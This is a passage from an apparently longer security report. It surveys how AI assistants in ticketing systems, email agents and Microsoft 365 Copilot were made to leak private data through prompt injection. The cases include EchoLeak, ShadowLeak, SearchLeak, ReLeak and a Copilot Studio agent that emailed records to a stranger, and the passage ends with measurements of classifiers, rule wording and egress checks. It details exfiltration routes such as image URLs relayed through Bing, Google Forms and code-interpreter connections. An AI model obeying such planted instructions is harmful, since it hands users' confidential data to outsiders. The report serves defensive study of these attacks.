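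Leaks through the web and leaks through tickets need different fixes. Salesforce could block leaks through the web for all its customers at once with a list of approved addresses. Such a list doesn't stop a leak through a ticket, because the reply is meant to reach the person who filed the ticket. The company answering the ticket has to limit what the assistant can read while it handles a stranger's request, or have somebody check the reply.

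### Configuration or flaw

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour he had found was intended, and updated its documentation. Costello largely agreed about the mechanism, saying in The Hacker News (2025) that "it's expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options", but he called the discovery alarming for that reason. In a general note on MCP that does not mention Cato, Atlassian calls the use of such tools with its products "a customer-elected action" and suggests granting minimal access and requiring human approval for changes. Cursor and Supabase also put much of the responsibility on whoever connects the tools.

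This argument has some merit. A vendor can't know whether a customer's tickets come from strangers or from the accounts department, and no patch will make it wise to give an agent full access to a live database. But the argument depends on the product's default settings. A customer who loosens safe defaults bears much of the blame, while one who receives a product with unsafe defaults has only failed to notice them.

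Cursor does best on this test. Supabase says that most programs of this type ask the user to approve each tool call, and Zenity's attack needed auto-run. Zenity replies that many people turn on auto-run because approving every call is exhausting. That is true and suggests a weakness in the design, but the user still chooses to turn it on. Cursor is harder to defend on its protection for outside files, because a user who had turned that on could reasonably have believed that Cursor couldn't reach those files.

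ServiceNow does worse, because its defaults let agents find and recruit one another, which Costello's attack relied on. AppOmni lists three conditions for this, all met by default: the language model must support it, the agents must be in the same team, and they must be marked as discoverable. ServiceNow grouped agents automatically when a customer published them to the same channel, often without the customer realising. A property that forces all of an agent's tools to run without supervision was off by default, which was safer. The attack also required tools that could act without approval, and AppOmni does not say whether the ready-made agents had them. An administrator who knew all this could have separated the agents and put the powerful ones under supervision, but that seems a lot to expect of someone who has just turned on a feature for sorting tickets.

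Supabase's server has a read-only mode, which would have kept Cursor from writing the stolen records into the ticket. Supabase recommends this mode "by default" in its documentation, but customers have to turn it on by adding a parameter to the server's address. The company warns that prompt injection remains its main concern even in read-only mode, because the assistant can still read private data and may have another way to send it.

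Customers decide whether to connect Atlassian's MCP server, but after that they had less choice than the note implies. According to customers, no setting in the spring of 2026 would make the assistant's comments internal. Atlassian's current list of tools marks the groups for deleting things and for managing projects as disabled until an administrator enables them, but the group that contains commenting has no such mark. This arrangement helps prevent damage, since a deleted ticket can't be recovered and an unwanted comment is a nuisance. To protect confidentiality, commenting would need the tighter restriction, because a comment can reveal data and deleting a ticket doesn't.

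In the remaining two cases, the customer was hardly at fault. Paganini (2025) notes in *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* that ForcedLeak affected only organisations that had Web-to-Lead turned on. But the feature is meant for collecting leads from a website, and the expired domain was on Salesforce's list. With Rovo, an administrator could have made the cautious choice and still lost the data.

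Whether a vendor calls such a problem a flaw affects who has to fix it. Salesforce accepted that it had a flaw and changed its own service, so even customers who had never heard of ForcedLeak benefited. ServiceNow made its documentation clearer, which leaves each customer to read it, work out which agents can recruit which others, and change the settings. A company that set up its agents before November 2025 has no particular reason to check the new documentation.

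## 2024 to 2026: assistants that read and answer email on their own

A stranger who files a support ticket can sometimes read what an assistant writes in it. An assistant that answers email gives a stranger a more direct way to get data, because it sends the reply to their inbox. If the model follows instructions in the stranger's message, it can put private data into the reply as plain sentences, without a link or an image. The fixes that became standard after 2023 do not prevent this, because they restrict the web addresses an app may load. An email also holds far more data than a web address.

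Some assistants now send replies without anyone asking them to. In the ticketing cases, an employee always gave the assistant a task first. An assistant that watches an inbox can start work when a message arrives, so the sender decides when it starts.

### Drafts, approvals and unattended replies

In the most cautious arrangement, an assistant drafts an answer that stays in the mailbox until a person sends it. Some products keep drafting separate from sending. For example, the email app Superhuman offers a connector for Anthropic's Claude, which PromptArmor lists as having separate tools for writing drafts and sending them. A user can let Claude write drafts freely but require approval before each one is sent.

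Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that was in preview in May 2026, sends Outlook email itself but asks the user to approve each action. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) recommends that companies prohibit the "Don't ask again" option, which turns this approval off. An employee who picks that option to save time lets the agent send email unattended, probably without thinking of the choice as a security decision.

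Other agents are designed to run unattended. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, an "event trigger" starts an agent when something happens, such as the arrival of an email. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, the trigger sends the agent a message with the details of the event, and the agent's maker can add instructions to that message. When the event is an incoming email, the model may therefore receive the maker's instructions and a stranger's text in the same message.

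Event triggers can use only the maker's credentials, and an agent that must run without interruption has to use them for its actions too. Microsoft warns that people who use such an agent may gain access to data through the maker's account. If the agent monitors a public inbox, anyone who knows the email address is in effect a user. Microsoft advises makers to narrow the conditions that set off a trigger and to test the agent's output. Administrators can also block event triggers entirely, which Microsoft mentions as a way to prevent data exfiltration.

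### A customer-service agent that emailed its records to a stranger

The consulting firm McKinsey built a customer-service agent in Copilot Studio, and Microsoft promoted the agent on its YouTube channel. In early 2025 Zenity Labs built a simplified replica and attacked it by email. The agent was meant to read customers' requests, fill in missing details from company records and forward each request to the right representative. Any email that reached its inbox would start it.

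Zenity's first emails got the agent to reveal the names of its knowledge files and tools. Zenity then asked for their contents by name. One reply contained an entire file listing which employees looked after which customers. The replica's file had only about ten rows, but Zenity says the agent could send about 100 at a time. Another reply contained dozens of customer records from Salesforce, which Zenity had connected in place of McKinsey's own databases.

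The agent's replies also made the attack easier to plan. The sender of the EchoLeak email had to guess what an employee would ask Copilot and what Copilot would find. Zenity could ask the agent what it had access to, get an answer within seconds and use it to write the next email. Zenity's attack was also zero-click in a stricter sense than EchoLeak, because no employee had to ask a question.

Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 13 March and released a fix on 24 April. It rated the flaw as critical and paid Zenity $8,000. Zenity's attack emails then stopped working. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Zenity concluded from its own tests that it was mainly a classifier that detects injections, and warned that differently worded emails would still get through. If so, the agent could still send company records to any address,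 and its safety depended on the classifier recognising every hostile email.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), which dates Zenity's report to 7 July, calls it sobering reading, though the reviewer is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports. Some caution is reasonable, because Zenity did not attack McKinsey's own agent, which may have had different settings, and the "entire CRM" (the customer database) it claimed to have taken was only as many records as fitted into one email. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a newsletter post about the research, says the researchers found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents that were discoverable on the internet, but many of these may hold nothing private or never send email.

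Zenity advises makers to list the exact addresses that are allowed to trigger an agent. This would suit an agent that deals with a few known suppliers, but a customer-service desk has to accept email from strangers. Limiting who the agent could email would have been less disruptive in this case. By Zenity's description, the agent forwarded requests to the company's own staff, so it may never have needed to write to outsiders.

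Microsoft (2026) lists agents that could leak data by email among ten misconfigurations it has seen in real organisations. It explains that when the model decides how to carry out a task, it also chooses the recipient and content of any email while doing the task. Microsoft recommends limiting which email connectors agents can use, disabling particular actions and requiring human approval for risky ones. It also provides searches for finding agents that can email external mailboxes or addresses chosen by the model.

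The list shows that companies run agents with this weakness, but Microsoft does not report that anyone has stolen data through one. It gives a believable example of how such agents come about. Someone on a support team connects a help-desk agent to a customer database, then removes the login requirement, expecting only colleagues to use it. Microsoft says security teams rarely receive an alert when such an agent goes live.

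### ShadowLeak and a request from OpenAI's servers

An assistant that can read a mailbox and open web pages can leak email even if it cannot send any. ChatGPT's deep research agent, launched in February 2025, reads sources and writes a report on them. Users can connect it to Gmail and have it research their email. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how the security company used an email to make the agent leak personal details from other messages in the inbox.

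In Radware's example, the inbox held a personnel email with an employee's name and address, along with the attacker's email. The user asked the agent to research that day's emails about a process for new employees. The agent read both emails, then put the employee's name and address into a URL on Radware's server and opened it, without asking the user or showing the request on screen. Radware calls this zero-click, though as with EchoLeak, the user had to ask for something first.

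At first, the agent refused plain requests to send out personal data, and when it met an unfamiliar web address, it searched for information about the address instead of opening it. Radware kept revising the email until it succeeded in every repeated test, though it does not say how many tests it ran. The perfect success rate therefore applies to one email, but an attacker could refine an email in the same way by testing it on their own account.

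Because the agent runs in OpenAI's cloud, the request went from OpenAI's servers to Radware's without touching the victim's computer or the employer's network. The employer's web gateway, browser policies and monitoring software therefore had nothing to inspect. In EchoLeak, by contrast, the employee's browser contacted a Teams address. OpenAI's check on image addresses did not help either, because it covered images in ChatGPT's answers. Radware saw no comparable limit on the pages the agent could open.

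Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it resolved on 3 September. Radware does not say what OpenAI changed. When it published its findings on 18 September, Radware called ShadowLeak the first zero-click prompt injection in ChatGPT to leak data directly from OpenAI's servers. Rehberger had already used a ChatGPT plugin to send out a summary of a user's email in May 2023, but ShadowLeak made the same kind of leak possible through OpenAI's own agent, without a plugin.

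Radware believes ShadowLeak would also have worked through other connectors, including Outlook, Google Drive and Teams, but demonstrated it only with Gmail. On 8 January 2026, Radware (2026) announced a follow-up attack called ZombieAgent, which again leaked data from OpenAI's servers. SecurityWeek reported that the attack used malicious emails and files and could persist by changing ChatGPT's long-term memory. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that OpenAI patched it on 16 December 2025, a little over three months after marking ShadowLeak as resolved.

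### Superhuman and a summary of the last hour's email

PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes how Superhuman's assistant leaked email after a routine request to summarize recent messages. The assistant fetched everything from the last hour, including an unopened email containing PromptArmor's instructions. That email only had to be recent, whereas EchoLeak's had to seem relevant to the user's question.

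The data leaked through a rendered image. Superhuman's content security policy blocked unknown servers but allowed Google's document server, which also hosts Google Forms. A form can record data contained in a web address for its owner to read. When the user's browser tried to load the image, it submitted the contents of the emails to PromptArmor's form. Willison (2026) identified the permitted server as the root cause. Bard and Writer had much the same flaw in 2023.

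In one test, PromptArmor obtained the full text of several sensitive emails in a single response, and in another test it obtained parts of more than 40 emails.

Fixing the policy alone would not have been enough, because Superhuman's assistant could also search the web and open any address. An injected instruction could therefore make it send email contents directly to an attacker's server. A newer product, Superhuman Go, leaked financial data from a connected Gmail account after the user asked about a page of online reviews that contained an attacker's text. Grammarly, which had recently acquired Superhuman, had a similar flaw in its document editor. PromptArmor considered this flaw less serious because the assistant seemed to read only the open document and the user's questions, so it would rarely process private data and a stranger's text together.

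PromptArmor sent its first report on the evening of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday and deployed its first fix on Tuesday. It deployed more fixes on 18 December and, after PromptArmor reported more findings, on 11 January 2026. The two companies disclosed the flaws the next day. PromptArmor ranked Superhuman's response among the best it had seen to an AI vulnerability. It was also faster than Microsoft's response to EchoLeak, which took five months.

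PromptArmor soon reported the same method of leaking data in a product from a much larger company. On 21 April 2026 it told OpenAI that when a user asked the company's Codex agent to sort through their email, the agent could load an image that submitted messages to an attacker's Google Form. The messages in the test included legal correspondence and financial plans. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

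### Mailboxes where employees report phishing

Many companies ask employees to send suspicious messages to a mailbox that the security team monitors. Some products that use a model to triage these reports also reply to whoever sent the report. A web search found no public case in which such a product leaked data this way. However, product documentation does show an exposure, and its size depends on what the model can read and who receives the reply.

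Microsoft's triage agent reads the reported message, opens files and links in an isolated environment, examines screenshots and searches the organisation's other security data for related activity. Microsoft says this requires permission to read reported emails, alerts and incidents, and that companies using the newer version for identity and cloud alerts must also give it access to those sources. An administrator can also run the agent under an existing user account, which lets it open everything that account can. Microsoft recommends a dedicated identity with only the permissions the agent needs.

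Analysts read the agent's explanation in the incident record. According to Microsoft, a separate feature emails the result to the employee, using prepared text for each of three verdicts: phishing or malware, spam, and no threats found. Administrators can customise the text in advance, but no model writes it. An injected instruction might cause a wrong verdict, so that the employee receives the wrong standard message, but it could not add another incident's details to that message.

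Abnormal AI, an email security company, uses a language model to reply to employees who report emails. Kavikondala (2024) explains in *AI Security Mailbox* that the company's software first judges the reported email, using data on how the employee and the organisation normally behave. The model then writes a personal explanation, which the product emails to the employee. The employee can ask further questions by replying, and the model receives the whole email thread each time. Abnormal AI now lets customers choose between model-written replies and a template.

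| Product | Who writes the text | Who receives it | What the writer has to work with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's triage agent | The model | Analysts, in the incident record | Reported emails, alerts, incidents and related security data |
| Microsoft's results email | Microsoft and the customer's administrators, in advance | The employee who reported | Only the verdict, which selects the text |
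| Abnormal's AI Security Mailbox | The model or a template | The employee who reported | The reported email, the verdict, general advice, the customer's instructions and any follow-up thread |

Neither company's documented design combines hostile email, wide access to incident data and a model-written reply. Microsoft's agent can read a great deal but writes for analysts. Abnormal's model writes to employees, but by Kavikondala's account it receives no notes on other incidents. The customer's instructions could still be mildly sensitive, since customers have put internal phone numbers, password rules and the name of the login software in them. Abnormal checks each reply for unsafe links and withholds it if it finds any, but that check would not catch private information in ordinary text.

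An automatic responder would expose more if it could draw on a full investigation. Palo Alto Networks sells an agent that finds out who received a suspicious email, who clicked on it and whether an account or device was compromised. The company's *Don't Get Reeled In* presents these findings as information for the security team. If an automatic reply included them, an employee could learn which colleagues had fallen for an attack, or an attacker could learn which computers to try next.

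### Who receives the reply

An employee who reports an email is the safest recipient for the assistant's reply. They already have the email, so a reply about it reveals little, and the attacker who wrote the email does not see the reply. If the model wrongly included details of other incidents, those details would stay inside the company unless the employee passed them on. This could still be a serious breach of confidentiality, for example if another incident concerned a colleague under investigation.

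Some organisations publish an address where customers can report suspicious messages sent in the organisation's name. If a model answers that mailbox, whoever sent the message also receives the reply, as in Zenity's test of the customer-service agent. A fixed acknowledgement would be safe, and so would a model that could read only the message it was answering. If the model could also look up related incidents, a person would need to check each reply, or there would have to be some other reliable limit on what the model could send.

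An attacker can forge the reply address on an apparently internal email so that the answer goes outside the company. The sender supplies the addresses that appear in an email, and the reply address may legitimately differ from the sender's own. When an employee uses a report button in Outlook, the system can identify the signed-in user who sent the report. When a report arrives at a mailbox that accepts ordinary email, the software has only the message itself to identify the sender, unless it checks the company's directory. Abnormal AI says its product works with both report buttons and mailboxes, but web searches found no public documentation of how it or Microsoft's feature handles outside reporters or forged reply addresses. A company can ask its vendor about these cases, or test the product with harmless messages before turning on automatic replies.

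The choice of recipient also matters for attachments. Abnormal AI's *Attach Safe Emails to GenAI Responses* (2024) describes an option to return the reported message with the reply once the software has judged it safe. This helps an employee who reported a real invoice by mistake, but a reply sent to the wrong address would disclose the invoice even if the model had written nothing improper.

Human review can catch such mistakes if it happens before the reply goes out. Lamar University's *AI Email Protection* tells users that both Abnormal's agent and a member of staff check every email reported as phishing. If the staff review came after an automatic reply, it could discover a leak but not prevent it.

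A mailbox to which employees report phishing can also create a risk for an assistant that never replies to its messages. *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) points out that Microsoft 365 Copilot can read any shared mailbox that the signed-in user has permission to open. If analysts can open the phishing mailbox, Copilot may retrieve a reported email when they ask about something else. The email filter that Microsoft introduced in July 2026 quarantines suspected injections, and the article suggests buying the licence that includes it for every shared mailbox that receives outside email. The filter is likely to help least with a phishing mailbox, because employees report messages that the company's filters have already let through.

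## 2026: repeated leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft's email filter of July 2026 came between two disclosures about Microsoft 365 Copilot. In June, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described how one click on a genuine Microsoft link could send an employee's email to a stranger. In December, Cato Networks described three attacks, which it called ReLeak, that needed no click. ReLeak came from the team that had found EchoLeak at Aim Security, which Cato acquired in September 2025.

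Microsoft has fixed all these flaws. Two of the four attacks sent data out through Bing, Microsoft's search engine, much as EchoLeak had sent it through Teams. The other two used abilities that make Copilot more useful at work, creating documents and running code.

### SearchLeak: one click on a Microsoft link

Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search finds information in a company's emails, meetings and files. A link to the search page can include a query. Varonis, a data security company, found that Copilot treated the query's text as instructions and followed them as soon as the page opened. Anyone could write such a link and send it to an employee by email or chat. If the employee clicked it, Copilot followed the sender's instructions with the employee's permissions.

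The EchoLeak instructions arrived in an email, so Microsoft's software could in principle have treated them as a stranger's, but the SearchLeak instructions arrived where the user's own request belongs. Training a model to put the user's wishes above the contents of an email does little if the stranger's text looks like the user's request. The rule that David C passes on would also have been hard to apply, because the software would first have had to detect that someone else had written the query.

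The link was also hard to recognise as dangerous because it led to a real Microsoft site. Tools that block phishing links were unlikely to stop it, and an employee who checked the domain would have found nothing wrong. Varonis advises users to inspect Microsoft 365 links that contain long, encoded queries. Few people will do this reliably, since ordinary links to shared files can be long and unreadable too.

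In the published example, Copilot looked up an email and put its subject line into the address of an image. Microsoft's safeguard against this made the browser treat any web code in an answer as plain text, but Copilot applied it only when the answer was complete. The browser displays an answer while the model is still writing it, so it had already requested the image before the safeguard took effect.

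The content security policy should still have blocked the request, because it did not permit Varonis's server. But it did permit Bing, whose search-by-image feature fetches a picture from an address it receives. The browser sent its request to Bing, and Bing's server then requested an address on Varonis's server that contained the subject line. The employee might have seen Copilot working for a moment and then an odd answer.

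A leaked subject line can contain a login code. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that such codes often remain valid for several minutes, long enough for an attacker to use one. Varonis says the attack could also have reached the text of emails, calendar entries, and any files in SharePoint and OneDrive that Copilot had indexed and the employee could open.

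Microsoft owns Bing, as it does the Teams service used in EchoLeak, so a policy that allowed only Microsoft's own servers would again have failed to prevent the leak. Varonis recommends treating any allowed site that fetches URLs on request as a possible route for leaking data.

Microsoft reserved CVE-2026-42824 for the flaw on 30 April, according to Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), and announced the flaw on 4 June. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates it as critical but scores it only 6.5 out of 10, partly because the victim had to click. It also states that Microsoft had already fully mitigated the flaw, that customers did not need to do anything, and that nobody had exploited it. Varonis published the details on 15 June without saying when it had reported the flaw, so it is unclear how long the repair took.

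Varonis also found one-click leaks in the consumer version of Copilot. Microsoft patched the first, Reprompt, in January 2026, about five months after Varonis reported it. The Cloud Security Alliance says Reprompt did not affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft took longer to patch the second, CoSnitch. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) dates the report to December 2025 and the patches to 18 August 2026.

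The named attacks do not cover every reported flaw. On 7 May, Microsoft published a record for a different flaw, CVE-2026-26129, under the same title as the SearchLeak advisory.

EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak were disclosed over the span of a year, and one of them concerned a consumer product with different safeguards. The Next Web was therefore not quite right when, by June, it counted them as three disclosures in six months that each got past the protections added after the one before. ReLeak provided much better evidence of a pattern of failed repairs.

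### ReLeak: an unread email

Simonovich published Cato's findings on 3 December 2026. ReLeak consists of three separate attacks, although *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft* (Tamilselvan, 2026) introduces it as a three-step chain. Like EchoLeak, each attack begins with an unopened email. When the employee later asks an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieves the email and follows the instructions in it. Microsoft's XPIA protection, which had missed the EchoLeak email, failed to stop any of the three attacks.

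The ReLeak attacks may, however, have exposed more data than EchoLeak. The EchoLeak email made Copilot choose from material it had already fetched to answer the employee. According to Tamilselvan, Copilot in the ReLeak attacks retrieved confidential information after it had accepted the email's instructions. If it ran a new search to do this, as in Rehberger's 2024 attack, a question about holiday rules could have exposed as much as a question about an acquisition.

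### An image, a document and a program

In the attack listed as CVE-2026-124115, Copilot put confidential information into an image's address. The browser requested the image from a Microsoft service, which Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, identifies as Bing. That service then made its own request to an outside server. Cato confirmed the leak when the receiving server logged information from an internal email.

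Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, points out that SearchLeak used a similar channel but needed a click. Microsoft said on 4 June that it had fully mitigated SearchLeak, but it did not patch the ReLeak version until 15 November. The June repair therefore did not close every route through Bing to an outside server. It may have dealt only with search links or unfinished answers, which would have been enough to stop SearchLeak, and left Bing as it was. Alternatively, Cato may have used a different part of Bing.

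The second attack, CVE-2026-124132, leaked data through Microsoft's servers and did not need the employee's browser to load anything. The email's instructions made Copilot create a document and save it to OneDrive or SharePoint, where Microsoft 365 keeps a company's files. The document contained a link with confidential data in its address. Microsoft's servers requested the link one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, although the employee had not opened the document or clicked anything. Cato reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.

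Cato did not see which program made the request. According to Tamilselvan, the researchers judged from its timing and technical details that it was consistent with automated link inspection. If so, the data leaked when software opened the link to check where it led. Slack's link previews also leak data because software opens the link automatically.

The delay would have made this attack hard to notice. An employee who closed the conversation after seeing a suspicious answer would not have prevented the leak, and the employer's network could not have inspected the request, because it came from Microsoft's servers. Unless somebody deleted the document, it would have stayed in the company's storage with the link inside and might have helped an investigator, whereas EchoLeak left little for a customer to find.

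In the third attack, CVE-2026-78501, the data went directly from Copilot to an outside server. Copilot has a code interpreter, which lets it write and run Python programs. According to Microsoft's documentation, the interpreter runs in isolated virtual machines, with no network traffic in or out. That isolation failed, and a program Copilot ran sent confidential data to Cato. Faisal reports that Microsoft rated this flaw critical, with a score of 8.6. Antipov adds that the original score was 7.4.

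A company deciding whether to let Copilot run code near confidential files could reasonably have relied on Microsoft's description. Atlassian's customers were in a similar position when they turned off Rovo's web search, because Rovo's other tool could still open any address. Companies can also give the code interpreter to agents they build with Copilot Studio or the simpler Agent Builder. Antipov writes that nobody has confirmed whether the flaw affected those agents.

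Cato's researchers found the weaknesses by directing their own AI agents, which wrote tests, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next tests accordingly. Copilot evidently refused some attempts, so its defences had some effect. But a refusal is now only a small setback for an attacker if software can study it and try again. Aim Labs had spent about three months working out how Copilot operated before it could demonstrate EchoLeak.

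### Rules that did not follow the data

In each of these attacks, confidential data passed from one piece of software to another, and a rule that applied to the first did not apply to the second. The image attacks are the clearest example. The browser obeyed the content security policy by contacting only Bing, but Bing's own rules allowed it to fetch a picture from an outside site.

The document attack bypassed the browser's rules. Since 2024, Microsoft had tried to keep outside links out of Copilot's chat answers, where a person might click them, but saved documents are full of legitimate links. Copilot saved the file and another program later requested the link, both fairly ordinary steps. The request apparently went through even though part of the link's address came from a confidential email.

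The code interpreter fits this description less well. Rules about images and links could not stop a program with its own internet connection from sending data out, so preventing leaks depended on the interpreter's isolation. Microsoft had put this restriction in the right place, but the isolation failed.

File permissions are similarly limited, as they were in EchoLeak. Tamilselvan points out that being allowed to retrieve something does not include being allowed to send it outside the company.

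In the comparison below, the times for ReLeak are ranges because Faisal dates Cato's reports to between 29 July and 20 August 2026 but does not give the date for each flaw.

| Attack | How the instructions came in | How the data left | Safeguards that failed | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Unread email | Image request relayed by Teams | Injection classifier, link and image filters, content security policy | About five months |
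| SearchLeak, 2026 | Click on a Microsoft search link | Image request relayed by Bing | Conversion of answers to plain text, content security policy | Unknown; fixed by 4 June |
| ReLeak, image | Unread email | Image request relayed by Bing | Injection classifier, content security policy | About 12 to 16 weeks |
| ReLeak, document | Unread email | Link in a saved file, requested by Microsoft's servers | Injection classifier; limits on chat answers did not cover the file | About 12 to 15 weeks |
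| ReLeak, code | Unread email | Direct connection from the code interpreter | Injection classifier, network isolation | About 4 to 7 weeks |

Tamilselvan recommends that security reviews check what is authorised each time one component passes data to another, especially if the same assistant can read sensitive records, create documents and run code. For Copilot, most of this work falls to Microsoft, because a customer can review its own permissions and connectors but cannot inspect how Bing handles an address or which background programs will read a new file.

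### Cato's verdict of "too little progress"

Faisal quotes Cato's researchers as concluding that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Their case is strong for attacks delivered by email. In early 2025 an outsider could direct Copilot by sending a message that nobody opened, and this was still possible in the summer of 2026. Cato attributes this to Copilot's inability to reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions, the same weakness that Greshake and colleagues described in 2023.

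Microsoft had never claimed to have solved that problem, and preferred to block the routes by which data could leave. ReLeak is therefore a fairer test of the blocks than of the classifier, and the blocks also did poorly. Rehberger had reported the image route to Microsoft in April 2023, yet an image flaw was the last of the three that the company fixed in November 2026. The other two routes came with features that Microsoft had chosen to add. Faisal observes that rendering images, writing files and running code each gave data a new way to leave. Blocking these routes can work only if someone checks each new feature for them before customers receive it.

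Microsoft's repairs look better. Microsoft closed the hole in the code interpreter, the most direct of the three, within about seven weeks and the other two within about 16 weeks, compared with five months for EchoLeak. It made all the repairs on its own servers, so every customer was protected without installing anything. Users of Anthropic's abandoned Slack connector, by contrast, had to find and fix or remove their own copies.

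Nobody is known to have lost data through ReLeak, but that is limited evidence that nobody did. The summary at the top of Faisal's article attributes to Microsoft the statement that no customers were affected. The body of the article says only that Cato knew of none, and Cato could not see other companies' Copilot traffic. When Cato published, two of the three CVE entries were still reserved, so Microsoft's full records of those flaws were not yet public.

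The number of disclosures is also a poor measure of progress. Copilot does more than it did in 2025, more researchers are testing it, and they now have AI agents to help them, so the count could rise even if each attack became harder. A comparison of how often hostile emails succeed now and how often they succeeded in 2025 would be more informative, but Aim Labs gave no success rate for EchoLeak, so that comparison has no baseline.

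Cato's ReLeak test may not have included Microsoft's newest defence, the email filter of July 2026. Cato sent its first ReLeak report at the end of that month, and Antipov, Faisal and Tamilselvan all leave open whether its test mailboxes had the filter. If the mailboxes lacked it, ReLeak shows that an attacker could beat Copilot's own classifier, but does not show whether the attacker's email would have reached a customer who had both the classifier and the filter.

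Cato sells products for securing AI, as Aim Security did before the acquisition, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that progress is slow. The evidence still supports much of that conclusion. Microsoft now blocks reported routes for leaking data more quickly, but after fixing SearchLeak, it had not blocked a very similar route through Bing by the time Cato found it.

Microsoft repairs Copilot on its own servers, so customers don't have to install a patch. But they usually learn of a flaw only after it has been fixed, and they can't confirm the repair by checking a version number. They have more control over how much data is at risk. The Next Web suggests tightening access so that Copilot indexes less material, which would limit the loss from an undiscovered flaw. Copilot would then give employees fewer answers, and the remaining email would still include messages from strangers.

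## 2023 to 2026: defences, from filters to control of information flow

Giving Copilot less material to index limits what an attacker can take but does not stop an attack. Vendors first tried to stop attacks by training models to ignore strangers' instructions and by adding classifiers to detect those instructions early. When attacks still succeeded, vendors restricted what data could leave through the assistant's answers and through requests made by apps and tools. Since 2025, researchers have also built assistants in which a stranger's text cannot determine where private data goes. These designs have the best security results so far, but they usually complete fewer tasks.

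### Classifiers and model training

Training makes a model less likely to obey instructions in an email or on a web page. Other defences change only what the model reads. A classifier may remove suspected instructions, or the app may mark outside text as untrusted or repeat the user's request after it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that these methods generally rely on what a model has learned, so they give no hard guarantee. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *SPIDES* that most defences in use are of this kind, and that attackers have repeatedly beaten them by adapting to them.

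*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) measured several such defences on one small task. Rahman and Kim gave an agent a made-up secret, allowed it to send the secret to only one trusted server, and asked it to summarise a web page that contained instructions to send the secret elsewhere. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, resisted plainly worded attacks in all 200 trials. When they reworded the web page's request, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40% of trials.

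Rahman and Kim then gave a second model the sole task of judging whether a web page contained such instructions. It recognised the reworded attacks in all 80 trials and raised no false alarms on clean pages. They call the 100% detection rate an upper bound because they had told the model what kind of attack to look for. An email filter must also let ordinary business requests through. Microsoft's classifier missed the EchoLeak email and all three ReLeak attacks.

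The wording of the agent's own confidentiality rule greatly affected how often it leaked the secret. GPT-4o leaked it in 31.9% of trials when told not to send it anywhere except the trusted server or reveal it to the user. With no rule at all, it leaked the secret in 38.1% of trials, a small difference given that two runs of the same test could differ by about 13 points. With a longer rule that listed forbidden ways of passing on the secret and added "in any form", there were no leaks in 120 trials. When Rahman and Kim kept the list but removed that phrase, leaks rose to 48.8%. A developer writing instructions for a support assistant would be unlikely to guess that one phrase mattered so much.

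These results come from older models taking a single step, with a secret that had no legitimate use in the task. The percentages also depend on the wordings that Rahman and Kim wrote, so they do not predict how often a current product would leak. They are better evidence that a rule or a model can look safe against one set of attacks and fail against another. For example, a version of Meta's Llama specially trained against injection resisted a standard attack in all 20 trials, but leaked the secret in 32.5% of trials with the reworded requests.

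### What a 1% miss rate means

Suppose a filter misses a share *p* of malicious emails and attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a filter that misses 1%, the chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker would need 69 attempts for an even chance. Cutting the miss rate to 0.1% reduces the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%, but an attacker who sends 1,000 emails again has about a 63% chance.

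Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that "in application security 99% is a failing grade". A spam filter that was 99% effective would be excellent, because one unwanted advertisement does little harm, but one successful injection can expose a confidential file.

Real attempts are not independent. If an attacker sends the same email 100 times, the filter will probably treat every copy alike, so the later copies add almost nothing to the chance of success. The company may also notice the first few and block the sender. Both effects make 63% too high. But an attacker can also learn from each failure and improve the next attempt, as Radware did when it revised its ShadowLeak email until it worked every time. The 1% is an average over a set of test attacks, and an attacker can write something unlike any of them. Once one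 email works, the attacker can send it to every company with the same filter.

A second filter helps most if it fails on different emails from the first. Two independent filters that each miss 1% of attempts would together miss one in 10,000, and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds would fall to about 1%. Classifiers trained on similar examples will probably miss many of the same attempts, so the gain is smaller in practice. Stricter filters also block more genuine mail. At a company that receives 50,000 emails a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would hold back 50 genuine messages daily.

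### Checking what leaves

If an injected instruction gets past the filters, the software can still stop the data from leaving. Vendors remove links and images from answers, and content security policies limit what a browser may load. An agent with its own web tool needs a further limit, because it can send a request that never appears in its answer.

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often an attacker's instructions in a web page made an agent contact the attacker's server. The agent was built on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and the user asked it to summarise the page. It contacted the server in 423 of 480 runs (88%), and in none of the 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the secret left only through the web request and the summary looked harmless, so a check on the agent's answer would have missed the leak.

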